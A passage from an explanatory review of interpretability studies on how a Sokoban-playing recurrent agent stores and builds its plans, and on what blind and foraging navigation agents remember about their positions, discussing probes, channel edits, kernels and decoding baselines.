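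Three attempts would raise the success rate anyway. If each box edit succeeded independently with probability 0.493, at least one of three would succeed with probability 1 − 0.507³, or 87%. The same calculation for agent edits gives 20%. The best-case figures are close to these, so they don't show that resistance to dead ends is the main reason single edits fail. Comparing success rates for safe pushes and pushes that would trap a box would test that explanation directly.

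Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies, starting with the levels. Bush and colleagues always used levels with a second route that also solved the puzzle, but on a hard level most alternatives to the agent's chosen move are bad, and a competent planner should reject them.

The edits also differ in how much of the plan they change. Bush and colleagues blocked the whole short route and kept it blocked. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, and suspect that the network malfunctions because the neighbouring squares still hold the old plan. The edit formula is unlikely to explain Taufeeque and colleagues' lower success rates, since plain addition had no visible effect on hard levels. In a nearly empty level, they steered a box through four moves and then stopped steering. On the fifth move, the agent computed a shorter route and abandoned the imposed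 one.

Finally, one study measures whether the agent eventually solves the level by the long route, while the other measures whether one particular move changes as intended. Repeated edits can succeed by the first measure even if some of them have no effect.

None of this explains why agent edits worked better than box edits in the handcrafted levels but much worse in the hard ones. The reason is probably that the player's steps usually serve the next push. In the handcrafted levels, however, the player could choose how to walk to the boxes, and edits to floor squares could determine that choice. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later noted that the network uses its representation of the player's route only when the player isn't pushing a box, and that their test had not separated those moments from the rest. The labels may also matter,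 since the 2024 agent probe predicted the direction in which the player would leave a square, and Bush and colleagues had found that one-square probes predicted this less well than the direction of entry.

Both groups conclude that the network plans mainly in terms of boxes and fits the player's movements around them. To find out how much each difference between the studies matters, someone would have to run both kinds of edit on the same levels and score them the same way.

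Taufeeque and colleagues also used probes to run the agent on boards of other sizes. The network's convolutional layers can process any size, but its final stage works only on the original size, so they replaced that stage with probes for the next action and combined the probes' outputs over the whole board. Without further training, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training boards in both dimensions. It used the same weights at every position, so its method of finding routes can't depend on having memorised particular boards.

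### Walking in circles

Thinking steps help mostly by preventing hasty pushes. In the levels that the agent solves only with six thinking steps, without them it puts the first box on a target about four steps too early. In one such level, it starts with the wrong box and soon blocks another from its target. With the thinking steps, it pushes the boxes in an order that leaves room for all of them.

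The agent gets no thinking steps in ordinary play, but it sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels, although the agent loses 0.1 points for every step. They argue that training favours pacing because it gives the network time to improve its plan before the agent does something irreversible.

Most loops begin within the first five steps of a level, when a plan is least complete. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 was 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes where the agent wasn't looping. F1 then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 points elsewhere. The faster rise is weak evidence by itself, because a worse plan has more room to improve.

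Changing the agent's timing is more informative. Forcing it to think for six steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early loops. The researchers also made the agent stand still when it was about to begin a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as it had without the intervention for at least 30 steps. Most loops therefore affected the rest of the episode through the time they took rather than the walking.

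Another possible explanation for these results is that an agent with an unsettled plan sets off in one direction, switches to another and ends up back where it began. Taufeeque and colleagues saw something like this in a level with two equally good routes, where the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. Thinking steps would eliminate these loops too, because the plan would settle before the agent moved.

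Retraining provides the best evidence against the explanation that loops are only a symptom of indecision. The original agent had no action for standing still, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that did. They varied the penalty for standing still from 0.05 to 0.1 points and kept the penalty for each move at 0.1. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more the agents did it, while the total steps spent looping or standing still stayed about the same or fell slightly. If loops came only from indecision, we would not expect standing still to replace them when its penalty was reduced. Some loops remained, and the researchers think that a small fraction are accidental.

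"Purposeful" here means that training rewards the delay, not that the network represents an intention to wait. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop reached an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network probably doesn't represent being in a loop.

### Whether the agent searches

Both groups agree that the agent represents future moves and uses them. They disagree about how it arrives at those moves, partly because they define planning differently.

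Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses the results to help decide what to do. Their definition doesn't require the agent to have an explicit model of the game. In slides presenting the work, they call what they found a "search-based planning procedure". The procedure extends routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, works on several routes at once, and changes them when problems arise.

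Their evidence for evaluation comes from changes in the decoded map. In one level, the map first showed a box going down a short corridor, although pushing it there would have cut the player off from another box and target. A few ticks later, it showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the map first showed two boxes going to the same target, the only one the first box could reach, and then showed the second box going elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, the route on the map changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the map sometimes changed and sometimes kept the old detour. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished. The kept detours also suggest that the network carries its plan forward, because the current board no longer explains them.

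These are individual examples from handcrafted levels. They show that the plan changes, usually for the better, but not why. The network may predict that a route will fail and reject it. Or each square's arrow may adjust to its neighbours as information about distant walls and boxes arrives, until the arrows fit together, without the network assessing a whole route.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan from a search. A plan is a sequence of future actions, and an agent causally represents it if a simple probe can extract it and editing the activations changes the actions to match. A search generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. By these definitions, they conclude that the DRC represents a plan and, with low confidence, that it doesn't search.

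The researchers looked for the values that a search would need. A probe that read a whole layer explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the agent's overall estimate of future reward. But probes on single squares did much worse, and their outputs showed no pattern that matched the values of different plans. The whole-layer probe probably just relied on the number of squares the player would still step on, since each step reduces the reward. The number of thinking steps the agent needed for a level also had little relation to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. This is evidence against a search that resembles A*, but the researchers acknowledge that the agent could be searching with different rules of thumb.

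They saw plans replace one another, such as a box route that first went down and right and later changed, but they found no evidence of several plans at the same time. Their probe was poorly suited to finding any because it assigns only one direction to each square. It can't show two routes that leave the same box in different directions, and competing plans would most often diverge there.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether repairing a single plan is enough. If the network keeps one plan and corrects it whenever it predicts a problem, it is planning by Bush and colleagues' definition. It is not searching by Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, which requires the network to hold alternative plans and choose between them by their value.

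Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later read individual channels instead of using probes, and found the competing plans and the selection between them that the 2024 study had not found. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both were briefly active before the stronger one suppressed the other. They now agree with the other group that the network builds routes from both ends and can backtrack. They also compare the strength of a route's activations to an estimate of its value. This comparison is less well supported, because the activations don't get weaker as a route gets longer, although every extra step reduces the reward. Shorter routes tend to be selected only because they connect the box to the target sooner.

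## How the Sokoban agent stores and builds its plan

A probe can show that the Sokoban agent's hidden state contains a plan, but not how the network's weights produce it. To find out how, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied individual channels and weights in *Interpreting learned search*, later published as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They used the same DRC network that the 2024 study had probed. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers. The team watched every channel while the agent played, proposed labels, and tested them by editing activations and weights.

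### Path channels

Most of the labels describe future moves. If a box-movement channel for "right" is strongly active at a square, a box will later leave that square to the right. The team uses the term path channels for the first three groups in this table, 59 channels in all:

| Group | Channels | What strong activation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave the square |
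| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the player will leave the square |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The player's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

In the team's view, earlier probes such as those of Bush and colleagues were combining information from channels like these.

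To check the labels, the team used linear regression to predict each channel's activations. For the box-movement channels, predictions based only on the objects on each square had an average correlation of 0.21 with the real activations. Adding the moves that followed later in the episode raised this to 0.66. Like the baseline for the earlier probes, the objects-only regression uses too little of the board to show whether the moves could also be predicted from the whole board. For the unlabelled channels, adding the later moves raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.40, so some of them probably carry information about the plan too.

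### Two boxes on the same square

An arrow on a map doesn't record when a move will happen, which causes a problem when two boxes have to cross the same square. If one box will leave the square to the right and a second will later leave it downward, the network represents the two moves in separate channels. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover moves about 10 to 50 steps away. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels and one of the 10 agent-movement channels are long-term.

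Together, these channels predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with an AUC above 95%. This means that if we randomly pick one square where the move will happen and one where it won't, the channels are more active at the first over 95% of the time. Squares without the move are far more common, so the channels can reach this score and still be active at many wrong squares.

Before the first push in the example, the short-term channels hold "right" at the shared square, and a long-term channel holds "down". The network's update rule explains how the second move waits its turn:

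c = f·c_prev + i·j

h = o·tanh(c)

Here h is the activation that other parts of the network take as input, c is a memory cell, and c_prev is its value at the previous tick. The network computes the gates f, i, j and o at every tick from the picture and the hidden state. Since j lies between 0 and 1, it controls how much of i enters the cell.

While the push to the right is pending, the short-term "right" channel keeps j low in the short-term "down" channel. The long-term "down" channel feeds o throughout, but this has little effect while the cell is nearly empty. After the push, filters that detect the box or the player in its new position cancel the arrow for the completed move. Once "right" is gone, j rises and "down" appears in the short-term channel. The long-term activation then falls on average, except in the channels for "up".

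### What the agent carries from step to step

The whole board is visible, so a network could compute its plan from scratch at every step. To find out how much this network relies on earlier computation, the team ran it on the previous image from a blank hidden state and inserted the resulting activations into chosen channels. This replaced the history in those channels with a single step of computation.

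| Channels without older history | Drop in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

These percentages appear to be relative to the original solve rate, because the team reports a 100% drop for some other edits that leave no levels solved, and the unedited agent solves only 76.6% of medium levels. If so, removing the older history from all the path channels lowers the solve rate from 76.6% to about 32%. Removing it from the 37 random path channels lowers the rate to about 45%, and from the 37 others to about 69%.

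The comparison between equal numbers of channels is the most informative because it shows that the larger drop isn't just due to editing more of the network. The agent depends mainly on history in the path channels, but the other channels also hold some useful history.

The network mostly preserves its plan by reading the previous arrows in h and writing them again at each tick, rather than by storing them in the memory cell c, which the LSTM design provides for this purpose. Replacing c with its average value at the start of every step lowered the solve rate by 21.3%, while doing the same to h left the agent unable to solve any level.

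Testing how well an agent can do without memory requires training one without it, because an agent trained with memory may have learned to rely on it. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained other Sokoban agents in two versions, one that carried its state from step to step and one that started each step afresh. At the largest of three computing budgets, two-layer agents solved 98.5% of easy test levels with carried state and 52.9% without it. Agents without carried state improved with more layers, but even with 16 they solved only 93.0%. Extra computation within each step can therefore replace much of the carried state, though it didn't replace all of it in these experiments.

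Anokhin and colleagues also probed agents that carried their state from one step to the next. An agent with four layers had a more complete map of the player's future moves at first, but one with two layers caught up over the next few steps. The two agents solved almost the same share of levels. We would expect this if the shallower agent spreads its planning over several steps.

### Building a route from both ends

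Kernels, the small filters of weights in a convolutional layer, determine how arrows spread from square to square. The boards below are a simplified, made-up example. B is a box, T is a target, # is a wall, and + is a square with both a down arrow and a right arrow. The outer edge is also wall.

```
   Start              Extended           Settled
   1 2 3 4 5 6        1 2 3 4 5 6        1 2 3 4 5 6
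A  . . # # # #     A  . . # # # #     A  . . # # # #
B  . B . . # #     B  . + → → # #     B  . ↓ . . # #
C  . . # # # #     C  . ↓ # # # #     C  . ↓ # # # #
D  . . . . T .     D  . + → → T .     D  . → → → T .
```

The network first starts short segments at the box and the target. The stage that reads the picture is linear, so the team could merge its weights with the next stage's into single 9×9 filters and see what each responds to. Some filters activate squares ahead of a box in a channel's direction, and others activate squares that lead into a target. On this board, two segments start at B2, one pointing right and one pointing down, and another starts at D4, pointing right into the target. Other segments also start but play no part in the solution.

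Plan extension kernels then lengthen the segments one square at a time. A box pushed right from B2 arrives at B3, so a forward kernel activates "right" at B3. A backward kernel activates "right" at D3, because a box pushed right from there arrives at D4. Other kernels add turns, but their weights are smaller, so a segment tends to continue straight until something stops it. Here, a turn at D2 joins the downward segment from the box to the rightward segment leading to the target.

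The team compares these kernels to a transition model, the part of a search program that gives the result of each move. The kernels encode where a pushed box goes next, but they don't simulate the whole board, because the network extends each box's route separately.

Obstacles produce negative values. The segment pointing right from B2 runs into the wall at B5, where "right" receives a strong negative input. The extension kernels spread negative values as well as positive ones, so this value travels back through B4 and B3 to B2 and weakens the whole segment, a process the team calls backtracking.

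Finally, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at each square. Suppose "down" has a strength of 0.6 at B2, "right" has 0.5, and each loses half the other's strength at every update. After two updates, "down" is at 0.25 and "right" is at only 0.025. Other inputs also affect the strengths in the real network, but the competition still turns a small advantage into a clear choice. Long-term channels aren't part of this competition, so a move planned for much later can survive.

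The earlier probe studies suggested that the agent plans from both ends, and the kernels show how it could do so. This part of the algorithm is easy to miss. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent but withheld Bush and colleagues' results. The research agents recovered 75.8% of those findings on average, but not the finding that the Sokoban agent plans from both ends.

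Each kernel reaches only one square away, but each of the three layers keeps its own copy of the plan, and these copies can extend a route several squares in one step. On a 20×20 board, segments grew 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

### Tests of backtracking and competition

The evidence for competition comes from a level with two equally good routes, one starting down and the other right. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the channels for those two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. This tests the proposed mechanism directly, but on only one handmade level.

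The researchers tested backtracking on the 20×20 board, where a segment growing back from the target enters a dead end. Normally, negative values at the wall weaken the segment, and an alternative turn replaces it. When they made those values positive, the network kept a route that went straight through the wall.

They then repeated the edit on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where an arrow had lost more than half its strength in one step just after the value at a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the negative value positive stopped the decline in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The team attributes the lower figure partly to competition between directions, which also produces negative values in short-term channels.

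However, the edit both removes a negative signal and adds a positive one, which the extension kernels would spread to the neighbouring arrow. The positive signal could keep an arrow active even if the arrow was fading for some other reason. Setting the negative value to zero instead would separate these effects.

### From the route to the next move

The agent-movement channels copy the box routes with a shift of one square, because the player has to stand behind a box to push it. To push a box down, for example, the player must be on the square above it. These channels also extend their own paths, which link the player to the boxes. Four next-action channels pick out the move at the player's square, and four others spread it across the whole board for the network's final stage to read.

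To measure how much each group affects behaviour, Taufeeque and colleagues edited activations at 10,000 recorded steps. They used the best-case score from the 2024 study, which counts a success if any alternative move can be produced:

| What the edit used | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
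| Box probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe (2024) | 20.7% |

The scores near 100% are weak evidence about planning, because editing a next-action channel is close to choosing the output directly. For boxes, the difference between the channels and the probe is small, and the margins of error overlap. The improvement for the player's moves is much larger, but 53.2% is still a best-case figure. If three attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 53.2% chance of at least one success would correspond to about 22% for a single attempt.

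The agent-movement channels score low partly because the test included pushes. During a push, the box's route determines what the player must do, and the next-action channels also receive input from the box-movement channels. Changing only the agent-movement arrow therefore leaves the signal to push unchanged. Scoring pushing and walking separately would show how well the agent-movement channels control walking.

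### Making the plan reach further

The network was already known to solve some boards larger than those in its training, but it failed on others that look simple. It solved a zigzag level up to 15×15 squares but no larger, and it solved the 20×20 dead-end level but not the 30×30 or 40×40 versions. On the 40×40 board, the arrows faded with distance, and the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

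To counter the fading, the team multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. They call this weight steering because it alters weights instead of activations. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and the dead-end level up to 40×40. At a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 board got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

The range is narrow because the effect of scaling the kernels compounds with each extension. Suppose an arrow keeps 80% of its strength with each one-square extension, so 11% is left after 10 squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves 66% after 10 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the signal triples over the same distance. The real network's gates limit such growth, but excessive strength could still prevent negative values from clearing a bad route.

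The successful repair supports the claim that these kernels extend the plan, since the team predicted the change in behaviour from its account of the weights. But the levels were handmade. Scaling only the path channels' kernels also worked less well, so long routes may depend on other parts of the network.

### Value, search and the order of the boxes

Whether the network searches depends partly on whether an arrow's strength counts as a value. Strength determines which route survives, and negative values from obstacles lower it. But strength doesn't measure expected reward. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two unfinished routes in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route, although every extra step reduces the reward. It chose the shorter route when that route had two squares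 left and the longer one had three.

The network therefore tends to favour the route it completes first, which is usually the shortest in ordinary levels. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the strengths "sort of a value function" in their slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. This evidence fits that qualified description better than the claim that the strengths simply are a value function.

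They also call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned model that itself optimises for a goal. The term covers very simple cases. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a forum post about the work that led to the Sokoban study, describes a network that solves a maze by spreading negative values from the dead ends until only the solution is left. The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer" but notes that it can pursue only a very limited range of goals. The Sokoban network does more, since it builds routes and chooses between them, but its goal also seems narrow. Much of that goal is built into filters that start and stop segments at targets, and the team did not find a separate representation of the goal that could be replaced with another.

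The account explains how the network finds a route for one box much better than it explains how the network coordinates four. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. They suspect that the unlabelled channels, which seem to matter more on difficult levels, contain rules of thumb that strengthen or weaken particular routes. If the network uses those rules to predict that one box will trap another, that would be evidence of the evaluation that Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires. If it only uses them to recognise familiar bad arrangements, it is closer to a route-finder that has learned which arrangements to avoid.

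The detailed analysis also covers only one trained network. The team expects other DRC networks to use the same algorithm because independently trained ones perform similarly and benefit from thinking time, but networks with different mechanisms could share both traits. The conference version checks networks from four other training runs, but it checks only their structure, so it can't establish that they use their channels in the same way.

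## What navigating agents remember about where they have been

Unlike the Sokoban agent, which sees its whole board at every step, many navigating agents see only their immediate surroundings. This makes navigation a good test of memory. Once a lake is out of view, the agent can walk straight back to it only if it has kept some record of the lake's location or of its own route.

Such a record could use allocentric or egocentric coordinates. Allocentric coordinates are fixed to the world, and in the studies below their origin is the place where the agent started. Egocentric coordinates are centred on the agent's body and turn with it. Suppose a lake is 30 squares east of the origin, and the agent stands 20 squares east of the origin, facing north. The lake's allocentric position is (30, 0), and its egocentric position is 10 squares to the right. If the agent turns east and walks 5 squares,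 the lake's allocentric position is still (30, 0), but its egocentric position is now 5 squares straight ahead.

An egocentric memory has to update every stored location whenever the agent moves. An allocentric memory can keep stored locations fixed, but it has to track the agent's changing position. An agent can work out its position by adding up its movements since the start, a process neuroscientists call path integration.

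### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without sight. The agents moved through 3D replicas of real houses towards a goal up to 30 metres away. At each step, an agent could move forward 25 cm, turn 10° left or right, or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the goal. Its input consisted of the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, its previous action, and a signal that it was close to the goal. It was rewarded for making progress towards the goal and for reaching it. The agent's three-layer recurrent network passed 3,072 numbers from each step to the next.

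The input already contained the agent's allocentric position, so decoding that position from the hidden state would not be evidence of memory. But the input never showed the walls. The agent could find them only by bumping into them, so it had to remember them to use them later.

The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never visited. To measure efficiency, Wijmans and colleagues scored each success as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, and each failure as 0. The blind agents averaged 62.9%. A simple algorithm that heads for the goal and follows any wall in its way averaged 46%, even though the researchers gave it the better direction at each wall. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, averaged 83.0%.

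Without memory, the agents almost never succeeded. The researchers tested how far back the memory reached by rebuilding the hidden state at every step from only the last k observations. Performance improved until k reached about 1,000 steps, in which an agent covers 89 metres on average. This figure is approximate because the agents had not trained with a shortened memory. But agents trained with a memory of 256 steps also did worse than those with unlimited memory. The agents therefore use information from hundreds of steps earlier, though this experiment doesn't show what that information is.

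An agent can also store a house's layout in its weights. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned nearly perfect routes there but failed completely in other houses. The agents trained in many houses couldn't rely on layouts stored in their weights, because each test house was new to them.

### What decoders recovered from the memory

Only one of the decoders in this study was linear. The others were networks with several layers, which do more of the work themselves.

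| What the decoder predicts | Type | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the last action caused a collision | Linear | 98% accuracy | 50% for random guessing |
| Floor plan near the agent's path | Nonlinear | 32.5% overlap | 12.5% with an untrained agent's memory |
| Position 100 steps earlier | Nonlinear | 1.0 m error | 3.2 m with memory from another episode |

For collisions, 50% is too low a baseline if most actions don't cause one, because always answering "no collision" would beat it. Still, the probe needed just 10 of the 3,072 numbers to reach 96% accuracy. The agent can detect a collision by comparing its position before and after trying to move forward. This requires remembering only one step, so the probe's success is not evidence of a map.

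Overlap between the decoded and true floor plans is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The untrained network received the same observations along the same paths, so the 20-point difference is due to training. But the decoder also learned what houses are usually like. When the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's memory is necessary for these predictions but not sufficient. Another useful baseline would give the same decoder a list of the places the agent had visited, to show how much the memory contains beyond the route.

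The results for sighted agents, which have less need to remember walls they can see, were inconclusive. The untrained network's memory gave slightly better floor plans than the trained agent's when scored by overlap (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained agent's memory did better on an accuracy score that weights free and blocked space equally (61.8% against 53.1%).

The decoder for past positions made larger errors when the agent had been on an excursion, a detour that loops back on itself. The researchers conclude that the agent forgets these detours because they don't help it reach the goal. Some of the difference could also arise because a decoder can use the agent's approximate start and destination to guess a direct route more easily than a detour.

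### Handing the memory to a second agent

Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether the memory was useful for navigation. After an agent reached its goal, they copied its hidden state into a second agent and sent that agent from the same starting point to the same goal. The second agent had the same design, but the researchers had trained it separately to start from such memories. Its efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent.

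Most, but not all, of that improvement came from the memory. In two controls, the second agent started with either an empty memory or one from an untrained network that had followed the same path. The second agent scored 13 points higher with the trained agent's memory than in either control, so the controls must have scored about 72%. Part of the remaining improvement arises because the second agent never attempted the episodes that the first had failed. Excluding those episodes raises the first agent's score to about 66%.

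The memory worked equally well for the return from the goal to the start, so it is probably not just a list of moves to repeat. It also helped the second agent avoid detours. The researchers labelled 216 episodes by hand and found at least one detour in 62% of them. These detours averaged 101 steps, and agents with the trained memory avoided far more of them than agents in the control conditions.

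The evidence for shortcuts through unvisited space is weaker. In episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 32 cm from the nearest point on the first agent's route, and 55 cm on the return journey. Wijmans and colleagues infer that the memory includes predictions about which unexplored areas are free of obstacles. But 32 cm is only slightly more than one forward step, and they don't give the same measurement for the control agents, which would also have strayed from the route.

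The second agent is in effect a powerful nonlinear probe, because it learned separately how to extract information from the memory. Its success shows that the memory contains useful information about the house, but not that the first agent used all of it on its own journey. To test this, researchers could edit the first agent's memory of a wall midway through an episode and see whether the agent takes a different route.

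### Foraging in a world mostly out of sight

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that can see but has to work out its own position. They modified Craftax to create ForageWorld, a 96×96 grid with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid. The agent sees only the 9×11 squares around it, about 1% of the world. Its reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half their maximum. Food runs out where the agent eats and returns slowly, so the agent has to move between patches to survive. Each episode uses a new arena and can last up to 100,000 steps, though the agent usually dies sooner.

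The agent's recurrent layer carries 512 numbers from one step to the next. A feedforward version often got stuck walking in small loops and died much sooner. The recurrent agent began each episode by making wide loops from the origin and back. Later it travelled more directly between food patches it had already found, including patches out of view.

The researchers used a regression to predict which patch the agent would choose in 7,978 decisions to return to a patch. The agents strongly favoured patches they had visited recently and those where they had seen more cows, and slightly avoided those with more predators. However, the regression had no term for distance. A patch the agent left recently is likely to be nearby, so the effect of recency could partly be a preference for short trips.

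### Decoding positions across time

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear probes on the 512 numbers to look for a memory of location. For each interval Δt, a separate probe predicted the agent's two coordinates Δt steps earlier or later. They fitted the probes by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights to keep the fit stable when some of the 512 numbers barely change during an episode.

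The probes decoded allocentric positions better than chance for up to 50 to 100 steps in either direction, and decoding improved during training. With egocentric coordinates, the probes performed at chance.

The team trained each probe on the first 75% of steps in each of many episodes and tested it on the last 25%. This split keeps the immediate neighbours of most test steps out of the training data. Training on such neighbours inflated the scores in the watermelon experiment. The split also makes the test harder in one way, because the agent explores more early in an episode and revisits more later.

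But the training and test parts of an episode take place in the same arena. If the agent passes the same lake early and late in the episode, a probe could learn the lake's position and then use signs of the lake in the hidden state to locate the agent. This is harder for a probe trained on many arenas, because similar lakes are in different places. The researchers varied the number of arenas to check that the probes weren't relying on such cues. A stricter split would hold out whole episodes, as *ALER* (2026) does when testing linear probes on another recurrent agent.

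The researchers describe their chance baseline as the average displacement per time step. This could mean the average distance the agent moves during the interval, which is roughly the error from guessing that it stays still. It could also mean the error from always guessing the agent's average displacement from the origin. The second baseline is much easier to beat over short intervals, since the agent can't go far in a few steps. Beating either baseline would not be enough to show that the agent plans.

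### A position code that training put there

The agent had learned to track its position partly because the researchers trained it to do so. They added a small output that predicted the agent's position relative to the origin, and penalised its squared error:

added loss = average of |predicted position − true position|²

The reward and this added loss, called an auxiliary objective, shaped the same hidden state. The agent never received its true coordinates as input, but they guided its training. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Forager*, point out that this gave the agent privileged information that the task doesn't provide.

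When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the auxiliary objective, the probes could no longer decode past or future positions better than chance. The position code therefore came from the auxiliary training rather than from reward alone, which greatly limits what the decoding results show about memory that emerges from learning to forage.

Removing the objective reduced the agent's reward in large arenas but not in small ones, and had little visible effect on how it moved. So the agent must have found its way without a position code that a linear probe could read. It might have relied on familiar terrain, or stored its position in a more complicated form that a linear probe can miss. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a 2026 study of language models in gridworlds, a nonlinear probe identified up to 75.7% of the squares on an 11×11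 grid, compared with 39.1% for a linear one. Fitting a nonlinear probe to the ForageWorld agent trained without the auxiliary objective would help show whether position was missing or just harder to read.

Earlier accounts of the project describe a smaller difference. Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) found "clearer" representations of past and future locations in agents trained to track their position in *ForageWorld*. Berg (2025) found the same with a different kind of recurrent network in *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents*. "Clearer" suggests that agents without this training also had some readable information about location, so the fall to chance may depend on the network or on how the researchers scored the probes.

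Other work also finds that the training objective affects how a network represents space. In *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (2023), an agent trained only on reward in a simple foraging task devoted more of its representation to places near the reward. An auxiliary objective that pushed the representations of different states apart spaced them evenly, regardless of the environment's layout. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) reports a related effect in transformers trained to produce paths without reinforcement learning. A linear probe could recover map coordinates with an R² of about 0.93 from models trained on exploratory paths, while models trained on shortest paths had no such clear map.

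The design of the network also matters. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) trained an agent to navigate a maze from what it could see ahead. Some of its units came to respond only in particular places, like the place cells in an animal's brain. But the network had a built-in circuit that passes each input along a sequence of units, which gave the agent a ready-made record of recent events.

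The blind agents had no auxiliary objective, so their memory of the walls arose from training on reward. Their knowledge of their own position didn't have to come from that training, because they received their position as input at every step.

### Why a decodable future need not be a plan

Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in the blog version of *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, call the decoding of future positions "a strong indicator of planning". They find it especially striking because the agent had no training objective for planning. However, the agent was also trained to track its current position, which may be enough to explain the result.

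Over 50 steps, an agent can move at most 50 squares, and it usually moves less. Trained ForageWorld agents slept for about 26% of steps and couldn't move while asleep. As with the hypothetical agent that moves to another room every 50 steps, a probe can therefore predict much about where the agent will be from its current position alone.

A made-up example shows how easily such a probe could beat either version of the baseline. Suppose the agent's east–west position has a standard deviation of σ = 20 squares, both now and 50 steps from now, and the correlation between the two positions is ρ = 0.8. The typical (root-mean-square) errors of three guesses would be:

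| Guess about the position in 50 steps | Formula | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The average position | σ | 20 squares |
| The current position | σ√(2(1 − ρ)) | 12.6 squares |
| The best linear prediction from the current position | σ√(1 − ρ²) | 12 squares |

The best linear prediction moves the current position 20% of the way towards the average position. Agents far from the centre tend to come back, so this prediction beats the guess that the agent will stay put. A ridge regression can learn this adjustment from the recordings, so it can beat either baseline without any information about where the agent intends to go.

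The results fit this explanation. If the hidden state held only the current position, past and future positions should be about equally easy to decode, and the reported range is 50 to 100 steps in both directions. The results for the blind agents are different. Wijmans and colleagues' decoder had to predict the distance and direction from the agent's current position to a past or future one, so knowing the current position was not enough. It could recover positions from 100 steps in the past, but it beat the baseline on future positions only over short intervals, such as 10 steps. Its errors were especially large when the agent was about to turn back, which makes sense because an agent that could foresee a dead end should have avoided it.

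The failure to decode egocentric positions in ForageWorld also suggests that the hidden state doesn't specify the agent's next moves. If it did, we might expect a probe to predict where the agent would be relative to where it is now. This isn't conclusive, because egocentric coordinates may turn with the agent's body, and a linear probe can't in general perform that rotation. Predicting the change in position along fixed north–south and east–west axes would avoid the problem. The ForageWorld paper's methods section describes the probe's target as a displacement, but its results describe positions relative to the origin. If the probes predicted displacement from the current position, their success would be better evidence of planning, though still not proof.

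The probes for past and future positions relied on many of the same units over short intervals, but on more distinct ones over longer intervals. This could mean that memory and planning use separate codes, but the fitted weights would vary more over longer intervals even with a single code, because predictions become less certain. Fitting two probes for the same interval on different episodes would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

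### A control and an intervention

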